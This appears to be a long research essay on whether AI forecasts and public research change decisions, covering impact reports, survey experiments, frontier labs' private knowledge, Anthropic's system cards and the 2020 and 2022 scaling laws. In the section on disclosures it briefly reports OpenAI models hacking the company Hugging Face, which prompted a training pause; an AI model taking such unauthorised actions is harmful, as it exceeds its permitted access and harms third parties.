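Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* claims that its work had "a direct impact on government policies". The evidence consists of consultations with Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the European Commission's research centre, a British government paper that discusses Epoch AI's work, and a submission to a House of Lords inquiry. These show that officials had access to the work and that some cited it. Epoch AI does not name a policy that would have been different without it.

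The counts are also hard to compare between years. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* gives more than 200 notable mentions in media and reports. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* gives 107 and describes this as twice the 2024 figure, which would put 2024 at about 54. Epoch AI presumably became stricter about what it calls notable, but neither report explains the rule. The website figures are consistent, since the rise from 229,000 users in 2024 to 987,000 in 2025 matches the stated increase of 4.3 times. A reader who compared only the published totals would conclude that mentions almost halved while the number of users quadrupled.

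Some mentions come from other forecasters. The 2024 selection includes *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the 2025 selection includes *AI 2027*. An investor who read either essay may have picked up Epoch AI's numbers without knowing it, and a search for Epoch AI's name would not find that investor.

The ten testimonials in the 2025 report are more informative, because some describe what people did. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI says only that he cites Epoch AI often. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center relied heavily on Epoch AI's database of computing clusters for a report on Germany's AI strategy, and says his report informed conversations with senior policymakers. Fox describes using the data in an argument, but he does not say what the policymakers did afterwards.

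Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving comes closer to describing a decision. His team has used Epoch AI's estimates as parameters in an analysis of AI timelines, and those timelines matter a great deal to where its money goes. He does not say whether the estimates changed the timelines or the grants. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, supplied most of the $7 million that Epoch AI raised in 2023, so it is not a typical reader.

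Epoch AI collects such accounts through a survey and has advertised on its website for stories of how its research "informed decisions, shaped strategies, or sparked insights". Someone who read a report and carried on as before has little reason to answer, so the stories can show that certain kinds of use exist but not how common they are.

METR publishes no such totals. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February highlights a single article, in *MIT Technology Review*, on what a time horizon is and how people commonly misunderstand it. The *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June highlights a *New York Times* profile and mentions that at least one government unit uses METR's software for running evaluations.

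None of these five reports attempts a counterfactual. Epoch AI would find one difficult to construct even if it wanted to and had the money, partly because much of the important use is confidential. For example, Epoch AI lists research it did in 2025 for Sequoia Capital Global Equities on trends in scaling reinforcement learning, a method of training models by trial and error, but outsiders cannot see how the fund used it. Epoch AI also says that it does not lobby or advocate particular policies, so investigators cannot trace its influence by comparing its requests with the law that passed, as they sometimes can with a lobbyist.

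### Experiments that show people information about AI

Experimenters can build a counterfactual by showing information to some people at random and withholding it from the rest. In March 2024 Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University did this with AI timelines for *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to read one of three texts, which predicted that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, nor more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. However, a university news article on the study, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, reports slightly more anxiety with shorter timelines, so there may be a small effect.

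As a group, people who had read any of the three texts worried more about unemployment than the control group did. Moving the forecast date by 34 years made little difference. This fits the view that public forecasts mainly attract attention, but it is weak evidence about officials or investors, who have more reason to care about the date.

In the one test of experts, short readings did not significantly shift their views either. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with a master's-level understanding of machine learning, or at least a year's work in it, rated various statements before and after a short reading. The result fits the idea that well-informed readers learn least, but the readings were not forecasts, and a short text is a weak test of anybody's opinions.

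Several experiments have measured whether new information changes people's plans as well as their beliefs. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar told German tax advisers how much of their work machines could do. The advisers had underestimated this and raised their estimates, but did not change their short-run hiring plans. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) told half of about 3,000 firms in a Bank of Italy survey how many competitors used AI and robots. Most firms had guessed too low, and the firms that were told the true rates planned to use more robots.

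Information can also discourage people. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* showed videos to 2,000 British and American managers. Evidence that AI displaces workers reduced their intention to adopt and promote it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect for a video. These are all stated intentions, and people often don't do what they say they will in surveys.

The closest evidence of a forecast changing a decision comes from Menkhoff's *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*. He randomly gave German firms figures on AI's measured productivity gains and on its adoption in their industry. A year later, the firms that received the figures were more likely to have adopted AI, but only if the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. The figures described the present, so the study did not test forecasts, but it supports the point that information is of little use to readers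 who cannot act on it.

In Menkhoff's study, beliefs rose among optimistic firms as well as pessimistic ones, and the firms became no more certain. Firms that combined old and new evidence in the textbook way would have become more certain, and very optimistic ones might have lowered their beliefs. Some firms may have responded more to the general message that AI works than to the number.

A study of ordinary investors outside AI, *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices* (2026), offers a better template. Researchers told half of a sample of an online bank's customers that past stock returns had historically been almost no help in predicting the next ones, then tracked all the sampled customers' later trades in the bank's records. Among customers who had believed that prices bounce back after a fall, those who received the information bought significantly less during the Covid-19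 crash months later.

That result depended on knowing what the customers believed beforehand, and the same would be true of AI timelines. Suppose one reader expects AI to reach some capability in 2028, another expects it in 2045, and both accept a forecast of 2035. Their estimates shift by seven and ten years in opposite directions, so the average moves by only a year and a half. Without each reader's baseline, a study would wrongly suggest that readers had learned almost nothing.

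New experiments are starting to measure actions as well as opinions. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered for June 2026, measures attitudes to AI regulation and whether participants sign up for training in new skills. *Anticipating AI* studies beliefs about AI progress and decisions about learning. Its researchers are keeping even the planned sample size confidential so that participants do not find out. None of the experiments described here show an AI forecast to government officials or professional fund managers.

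### Showing that a decision changed

The hardest source of error to remove is a common cause. If a company releases a much stronger model in March, METR's chart may rise in April and a ministry may order more chips in May. The order would follow the chart's rise even if nobody at the ministry had seen the chart.

Dated drafts can help show whether a forecast influenced a plan, and freedom of information laws sometimes make them available. In the energy ministry example, current demand is 100 megawatts and the plan covers four years. A January draft assumes growth of 50% a year and reserves about 500 megawatts. The forecast of annual doubling appears in February, and the March draft uses it and reserves 1,600. If the growth figure changed to exactly the published one while the rest of the draft stayed the same, the forecast is a likely cause. But if an email from January shows that the minister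 had already asked for 1,600 megawatts, the officials were looking for a number to justify it.

Corrections can also show who uses a forecast, because they change a published figure when nothing has changed in AI itself. In early 2026 METR corrected a modelling error in its time-horizon estimates. A reader who revised a calculation by the corresponding amount just afterwards was almost certainly using METR's numbers. A reader who kept quoting the old values had probably copied them from elsewhere or stopped following METR's updates.

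Randomly assigning who sees a forecast would be the strongest test of its effect, but a researcher cannot hide a public forecast from the control group. The researcher can instead invite a random half of the officials to a briefing and let the others find the forecast for themselves. Suppose 80% of the invited officials learn the forecast's contents and 12% revise a plan, compared with 30% and 7% of the others. The invitation caused an extra 50 in every hundred to learn the contents and an extra five to revise a plan. If the invitation affected plans only by conveying the forecast, the forecast changed the plans of about one in ten of the officials who learned its contents because of the invitation.

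A study would need about 535 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12% and 7% at the usual significance level. Researchers can find that many firms, as Menkhoff did and as Cullen and colleagues did. Few countries, if any, have more than a thousand officials who decide how much computing power the state will buy, so the best available evidence for governments is probably dated drafts, examined one decision at a time.

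## What frontier laboratories know before the public does

The further ahead of the public a frontier laboratory already is, the less it learns from public forecasts. Outsiders cannot measure that lead directly, but Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has guessed that inside information gives about 2.5 months of foresight, and he has explained in some detail how he arrived at the figure.

### A crystal ball or a job

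Shlegeris imagined two ways of improving his knowledge. In one, a crystal ball tells him everything he would otherwise know n months from now. In the other, he takes a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and gets the private information that normally comes with it. He asked how large n would have to be for him to value the two equally.

He counted only information that helps make AI go well. A trick that cut the cost of training by a third might be worth a lot of money to a rival company but almost nothing in his estimate. His estimate is therefore a poor guide to what a follower or an investor would pay for the same access, which could be much more. He also left out the other advantages of the job, such as using the newest models for research.

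The 2.5-month figure is Shlegeris's guess. He says it is close to the median view of the laboratory staff he asked, but he does not say how many he asked, and he would like somebody to do a proper survey. Companies also keep some projects secret from most of their staff. He thinks a technical job at a laboratory closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a researcher like him and the chief executive. Months are also an inconsistent measure, since more happens in 2.5 months when AI is advancing faster.

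Shlegeris thinks the most important private information is about safety: how companies train a model's character, what goes wrong when they do, and how their managers react to evidence that a model is misbehaving. He ranks early knowledge of what models can do second, and secret algorithms last. So much of the value he sees in inside access comes from subjects that timelines and benchmarks do not cover.

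### Head starts and surprises

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. During those months its staff knew that the model was better than outsiders had reason to expect. The head start was longer with o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. An early version called Q* existed by November 2023, and OpenAI released o1 ten months later. Outsiders who wrote timelines in the spring of 2024 lacked evidence about reasoning models that people at OpenAI already had.

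Shlegeris believes that OpenAI's staff learned early that more reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself produce enormous gains. Knowing this would have helped outside forecasters, at least one of whom had written a scenario that depended partly on such gains. People at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them.

Insiders knew much less about other people. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 seems to have surprised even those who had worked on it, although they had all the technical facts about the model. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that anyone could download, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American laboratories. Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method behind o1.

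Replies to the post raise some doubts about the estimate. One commenter says that release dates understate the head start, because people inside a laboratory may be working on an idea years before the company knows it will succeed. But many such ideas fail, and insiders cannot know in advance which ones will. The same commenter has the impression that trade secrets spread between laboratories much more readily than they reach open-source developers. Shlegeris, however, infers from the small gap between open and closed models that there are few important secrets. Both could be right if open developers train on the outputs of closed models, which would let them copy the results without knowing the methods. Another commenter warns that employees who are sure they have the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it.

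### What a laboratory cannot see from inside

A laboratory's own records contain little about its rivals' unreleased work. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It adds that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Anthropic could not verify from its internal data alone that those developers had slowed down or paused.

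Laboratories can buy access to each other's released models and test them, but some models are never sold. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in a programme for finding security flaws. Epoch AI combined cybersecurity benchmarks into a single score and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Unless OpenAI had private access to Mythos Preview, an outside estimate like this was probably among its best evidence about Anthropic's lead. But scores existed for both an early internal version and the much stronger version that partners received, and anyone who relied on the early one would have underestimated the gap.

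Outside measurement also puts companies on a common scale. In March 2026, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on a ranking based on users' votes. Under the usual formula, a 22-point gap means that the leader would win about 53% of direct comparisons with the fourth-placed model. A company's own tests might have suggested a much larger lead, since it chooses which tests to run.

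Laboratories often receive test results for their own models before anyone else. Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Opus 5 for Anthropic before its release in July and scored it at 61, against 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 for the Chinese model Kimi K3 (*Opus 5*, 2026). The published score was therefore news mainly to Anthropic's competitors.

An outside tester may also have material that the laboratory lacks. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that one of the company's partners gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, which no company could have trained on. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for its predecessor, but it tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The system card also describes tests by METR and Epoch AI whose findings Anthropic used in its own risk assessment.

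### Epoch AI's index in Anthropic's system cards

By early 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability had become too easy for its models. METR reviewed the company's February risk report and found that Anthropic had based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Two months later, in the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a measure it had adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

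The index assumes that every benchmark has a difficulty and every model an ability, and estimates both from the pattern of scores. Examiners can use the same method to compare pupils who took different exams, as long as enough of the exams overlap. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. It puts public evidence about rivals and private evidence about Claude on the same scale. The two sets of data have few tests in common, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with the public ones.

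Anthropic checked whether its best models' scores were rising faster by fitting one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one. If scores had risen by 10 points a year and then by 20, the ratio would be 2. Anthropic tried three dates and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The range is wide because the later line is fitted to very few models and few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

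Most of the range of those ratios was above 2, which could have been alarming. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to judge whether automation has dramatically accelerated its research, and it looks for a sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. The company concluded that progress had sped up for other reasons. In interviews, the researchers responsible for the gains it could identify said that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It also found that early claims of major discoveries by Mythos Preview had shrunk when staff checked them.

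Anthropic also argued that progress does not speed up as much as researchers' productivity. Technical staff estimated that the model multiplied their output by about four. But testing new ideas also takes computing power, and Anthropic calculated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, these figures imply that a fourfold uplift makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Readers outside the company could not have made this estimate without Anthropic's figures.

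The system card is a good example of using the index in a calculation. The index grew out of the same "Rosetta Stone" research that Google DeepMind applies to its own models, so Anthropic adopted a method that a rival had helped pay for. The index is less likely to have changed Anthropic's decision. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had not crossed the company's threshold mainly because employees used the model every day and did not think it could replace them.

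Anthropic repeated the calculation in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). The new model scored 162.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and Mythos 5, an earlier and more restricted model, scored 161.3. Both were above the older trend, but Anthropic did not think the trend had steepened any further. Its internal measures of research speed also did not jump after employees began using Opus 5. The company published little about those measures "for competitive reasons".

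In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". The index only partly addresses this complaint. It can draw on a wide range of benchmarks, including rivals' results, but it also becomes imprecise when a model saturates most of them, and employees' impressions remained the most important evidence.

### Public benchmarks beside private records

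Anthropic used outside measurements differently in *When AI builds itself*. After a short introduction, the essay gives METR's time horizons for Claude models since March 2024, then discusses two public benchmarks that models had mastered, one for repairing software and one for reproducing published research. Anthropic then presents detailed internal evidence, which it introduces by explaining that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

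Anthropic used the public charts in an argument meant for outsiders. It had its own records of how often Claude succeeded at its employees' tasks, so it may have learned little about Claude from the charts. But they let readers check part of the argument without relying on Anthropic's word.

One outside finding affected how Anthropic interpreted a survey of its own staff. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Surveying the staff again would not reveal this bias. Anthropic did not say how large a correction it made, so it is hard to tell how much METR's finding mattered.

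### Internal figures made public

In the same essay, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It warned that the second figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code regardless of quality.

Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A rival or investor who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate the model's judgement.

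In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the company used Slack messages and other work records to rate each kind of research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3, where AI collaborates closely with people, or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic acknowledged in its post that its own models did the rating.

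The scale came from Epoch AI, which had proposed a standard list of the tasks in AI research, partly so that laboratories could describe in their model reports where AI helps. The scale's ratings run from 0 to 5, according to Envisioning, a technology research site. As with the capabilities index, Anthropic used an outside method with private data.

The share of a company's work that AI leads doesn't determine how much faster the company works. If AI leads 26% of the work, that work took 26% of researchers' time, AI reduces this time to nothing, and everything else takes as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be lower, because supervising AI takes time, or higher, because AI speeds up some of the other work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes also tracking other quantities, including how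 researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget is spent on capital. Anthropic did release some related numbers. About 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety in one week of July.

OpenAI published its own figures earlier in September in *Research acceleration*, which announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. Ramez Naam's much shorter estimate, an 80% success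 rate on tasks of about 16 minutes, came from the same OpenAI release. Readers could find support in the release for either fast or slow progress, depending on how much human help and how many failures they accepted.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused some training after its models hacked the company Hugging Face, Shirin Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, competitors badly need news that a rival has stopped. But OpenAI reported the pause itself, it covered only part of the company's work, and competitors had no way to check it.

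Rivals probably learned something from these disclosures, since each could compare the other's research with its own in some detail for the first time. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic measured the share of work that AI leads and OpenAI measured the length of tasks it completes. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar measurements, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. Investors and foreign governments presumably learned more, since they had no such research teams of their own. All of them relied on figures the companies had chosen to release. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, so the company had an interest in showing that AI research was speeding up. That interest does not make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want outside verification. Anthropic has promised to give independent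 evaluators access similar to that of its employees.

### Why the head start may change

Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term. He doubts that OpenAI could now hold back a leading model for seven months, because its lead has narrowed since ChatGPT. Anthropic published its evaluation of Mythos Preview a month after it began using the model internally, though it did not put the model on general sale. The two intervals are not quite comparable, since the seven months run from the end of GPT-4's pretraining and the month runs from the start of internal use. Still, forecasters heard about Mythos Preview much sooner than they had about o1.

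Disclosure laws may help some readers more than others. California's SB 53 requires companies to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of models they use internally. The reports give one government information about unreleased models, but competitors and investors would see only what the office made public. Embedded evaluators may also learn a great deal that they cannot publish, as METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic shows.

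The gap could widen again if one company pulled clearly ahead because its AI was speeding up its research. A company confident of its lead would be under less pressure to release its best model and could keep it for its own researchers. Shlegeris points out that products can also hide what a model does. A customer using a coding agent or research assistant may not be able to tell how the underlying model works, and higher margins give companies a reason to sell such applications.

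Anthropic has already given its staff more than its customers get. According to a forum reader who quoted the first version of the system card for Claude Fable 5, the company said it had limited the model's usefulness for building competing frontier models, and that users would not be able to see when the limits applied. An outsider who tested Fable 5 on such work could have mistaken a deliberate restriction for a lack of ability. The revised card's change log describes these limits as a prior version of the safeguards, so Anthropic has since changed them.

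Shlegeris worries most that delays will grow just as AI research accelerates. A two-month lag could then make much outside research irrelevant, and the public might hear of an important decision only after it had become irreversible. If every company became more secretive, each laboratory would still know more than the public about its own models, but it would know less than it does now about its rivals' models. Outside estimates of rivals' data centres would then be more valuable to it.

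## The published scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

OpenAI published a detailed scaling law in 2020, and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) published one in 2022 that contradicted it. The two papers are a good test of what followers learn from public research because developers at the time usually disclosed the size of their models and the amount of text they trained them on. An outsider can therefore compare each model with the advice that was public when its makers designed it.

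### OpenAI's law

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Its loss measures how bad those predictions are. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured how the loss fell as they increased the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) and the training compute (C). When only one of these held a model back, the loss followed a power law:

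- loss ∝ N^−0.076
- loss ∝ D^−0.095
- loss ∝ C^−0.050, if the developer divides the compute between size and data in the best way

Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by about 6% and doubling the compute by about 3%. Because these gains were predictable, a developer could train some small models, extend the trend and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

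Size and data compete for the same compute. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

With a fixed compute budget C, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." By their estimate, a developer with ten times as much compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as many tokens.

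GPT-3, which OpenAI published four months later, closely fits the 2020 paper's advice. It has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. For that much compute, the paper's formula gives a model of about 190 billion parameters trained on about 280 billion tokens. All ten people who wrote the scaling paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so OpenAI presumably used the formula to choose GPT-3's size.

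The 2020 paper gave careful readers some reasons to doubt its scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues mentioned a 2017 study which had found that data should grow faster than model size. They noted that researchers usually trained smaller models for longer than the law recommended, which they attributed to hardware limits. They also showed that their own equations contradicted each other at very large scale, which seemed a long way off in January 2020. The law therefore had to fail by about 10^12 parameters and 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten.

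### DeepMind's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division of compute in three ways. They trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time each, and noted which size had reached the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each one. The loss formed a valley, with its lowest point at the best size for that budget. Finally, they fitted the results to a single formula:

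loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss due to the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The other terms are the added loss from having too few parameters and too little data.

| Estimate | Growth of best model size | Growth of best number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |
| Four training lengths per size | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
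| Nine fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |

All three of DeepMind's estimates imply that model size and training data should grow in about equal proportion. The estimate from training lengths gives about 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 205 billion for one with 10 billion, which is the origin of the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The rule is rough, because for a model with 67 billion parameters the estimate from fixed budgets gives about 25 tokens per parameter and the fitted formula gives about 61.

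Under the rule, D is 20 × N, so the compute is 120 × N². GPT-3's training compute of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP would then be enough to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens. GPT-3 was more than three times as large and was trained on less than a third as much text.

DeepMind tested the rule at full scale. Its largest model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. In a public forecast from 2021, 73 forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that score more than a year early.

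The comparison with Gopher was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. In a test on much smaller models, the new training setup clearly beat Gopher's. But in a direct test of the two laws at 10^21 FLOP, the 2.8-billion-parameter model chosen using DeepMind's law beat the 4.7-billion-parameter model chosen using OpenAI's.

Researchers still disagree about why the 2020 law was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind mainly blamed the way OpenAI had lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model during training. OpenAI had used the same long schedule for every model and measured shorter runs partway through it, which made them look less effective than they would have on a schedule of their own length. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduces OpenAI's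 result on two datasets and finds that this explanation is not essential. It attributes the error to how OpenAI counted the computation in the last layer, how long it spent raising the learning rate at the start, and how it tuned the optimiser for models of different sizes. With these corrected, the result agrees very well with DeepMind's.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the difference to OpenAI's leaving the parameters that convert tokens into numbers out of its count of model size. These are a large share of a small model and a small share of a large one, so leaving them out made the best size appear to grow too fast. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals in DeepMind's paper, one of which, for an exponent in the fitted formula, was only 0.001 wide. DeepMind's finding that model size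 and training data should grow about equally has held up much better.

### Large models on few tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that developers had followed the 2020 law and GPT-3's training setup, and so kept training larger and larger models on about 300 billion tokens. The published sizes fit this claim, but they do not show whether the followers used the law or just copied GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens used | Tokens under the 2020 law |
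|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | about 280 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | about 280 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 320 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | 270 billion | about 370 billion |

The last column applies OpenAI's formula to each model's compute. The recommended number of tokens rises so slowly with compute that a developer who applied the law would have made almost the same choice as one who copied GPT-3's 300 billion. The two numbers differ much only for Megatron-Turing NLG, which used fewer tokens than either would suggest.

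Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, justify the model's size by the improvements that larger models had already brought. Their account of the model's configuration contains no scaling-law calculation, so the paper is at most weak evidence that they used the 2020 law. There is better evidence that they used the GPT-3 paper in a calculation, because they plotted its learning rates (the sizes of the adjustments made during training) against model size and extended the line to 530 billion parameters.

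The law could also have reached NVIDIA without anyone there reading the paper. Rewon Child co-wrote the 2020 paper and the GPT-3 paper before co-writing the Megatron-Turing NLG paper at NVIDIA. When a researcher changes employers, a follower's later paper may suggest that the follower learned something from a publication, when it had hired someone who already knew it.

### LLaMA and Cerebras-GPT

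Meta's LLaMA models, released in February 2023, have a much clearer connection to DeepMind's paper. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) say that the Chinchilla law inspired their approach and explain why they did not follow it exactly. DeepMind had asked how to get the best model from a given training budget, but a company that serves a model to many users also pays each time somebody uses it. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so it can be worth training it on far more data than DeepMind recommended for its size.

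| LLaMA model | Tokens used | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion parameters | 1.0 trillion | 149 |
| 13.0 billion parameters | 1.0 trillion | 77 |
| 32.5 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 43 |
| 65.2 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 21 |

Touvron and colleagues' largest model almost matches DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, but their smallest used more than seven times as many tokens as the rule recommends. They noted that DeepMind recommended 200 billion tokens for a model of 10 billion parameters, while their own smallest model was still improving after 1 trillion.

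DeepMind's fitted formula suggests that this departure hardly raised the loss of Meta's models. With the smallest model's compute, the rule of 20 would have produced a model of about 18 billion parameters, roughly three times the size of Meta's, and the formula predicts a loss of about 2.06 for both. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) also found that, in DeepMind's results, large changes in the balance between model size and data changed the expected loss surprisingly little.

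Meta at least used DeepMind's findings in its argument for LLaMA, and they probably changed its decision about model size. In May 2022 Meta had released OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model built along the lines of GPT-3 and trained before DeepMind's paper came out. Less than a year later, its largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters. Different people led the two projects and Meta has not published its plans, so something else may have caused the change. But Touvron and colleagues stated DeepMind's recommendation, tested it and explained why they departed from it, which is more than most followers do.

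Cerebras, an American chip maker, followed the rule of 20 more literally, training a family of open models with up to 13 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. It tested other ratios on a public dataset to check that 20 was close to the best choice. Cerebras also wanted to demonstrate its hardware and would presumably have trained some models anyway, but it took the ratio from DeepMind's paper. To compare its results with DeepMind's, it had to estimate data points from one of the published charts.

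### What the paper saved a follower

No follower seems to have published a count of the failed training runs it avoided, but DeepMind's fitted formula gives a rough estimate of the compute a follower could have saved. The formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for a model with GPT-3's size and amount of training data. By the same formula, a follower could have reached that loss by training a model of 32 billion parameters on 640 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 39% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

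A smaller model trained on more data would have saved even more compute in the case of Megatron-Turing NLG. That model used about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the point by which Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail. This was 2.7 times GPT-3's compute, yet the formula predicts a loss only about half a percent lower. It also predicts that a model of about 36 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would have matched that loss with less than a fifth of the compute. On the 2,048 chips that Meta used for its largest LLaMA model, running at the same speed, training would have taken six days instead of 33. These are only estimates, because the formula was fitted to models with at most 16 billion parameters, but benchmark results are consistent with them. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Megatron-Turing NLG scored 76.6%, GPT-3 76.2% and Chinchilla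 77.4%.

A follower could have found the mistake for much less than the mistake cost. Each of the two models in DeepMind's direct test of the laws used about 0.3% of GPT-3's compute, so a company that could afford to copy GPT-3 could easily have afforded the test. DeepMind's paper was probably useful to followers in large part because it showed them that a seemingly settled question was worth reopening. The laws, which had been public for two years, were right that scale brings predictable gains but wrong about how to use it. The older habit of training smaller models for longer was closer to correct.

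DeepMind's paper did not provide the training data that followers needed. Microsoft and NVIDIA had collected 339 billion tokens, enough for a model of only about 17 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 530 billion parameters would have needed more than 10 trillion tokens. DeepMind also kept Chinchilla and its training text for its own researchers.

Meta still built a model comparable to Chinchilla from public data in under a year. The largest LLaMA model beat Chinchilla on all five common-sense tests for which Touvron and colleagues give both scores. It was a few points behind on MMLU, and they suspected the cause was having only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, when the larger laboratories had up to two terabytes of books. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with about a quarter of its training compute. The scaling law explains only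 part of this gain, because better data filtering and several improvements in model design also contributed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic already knew

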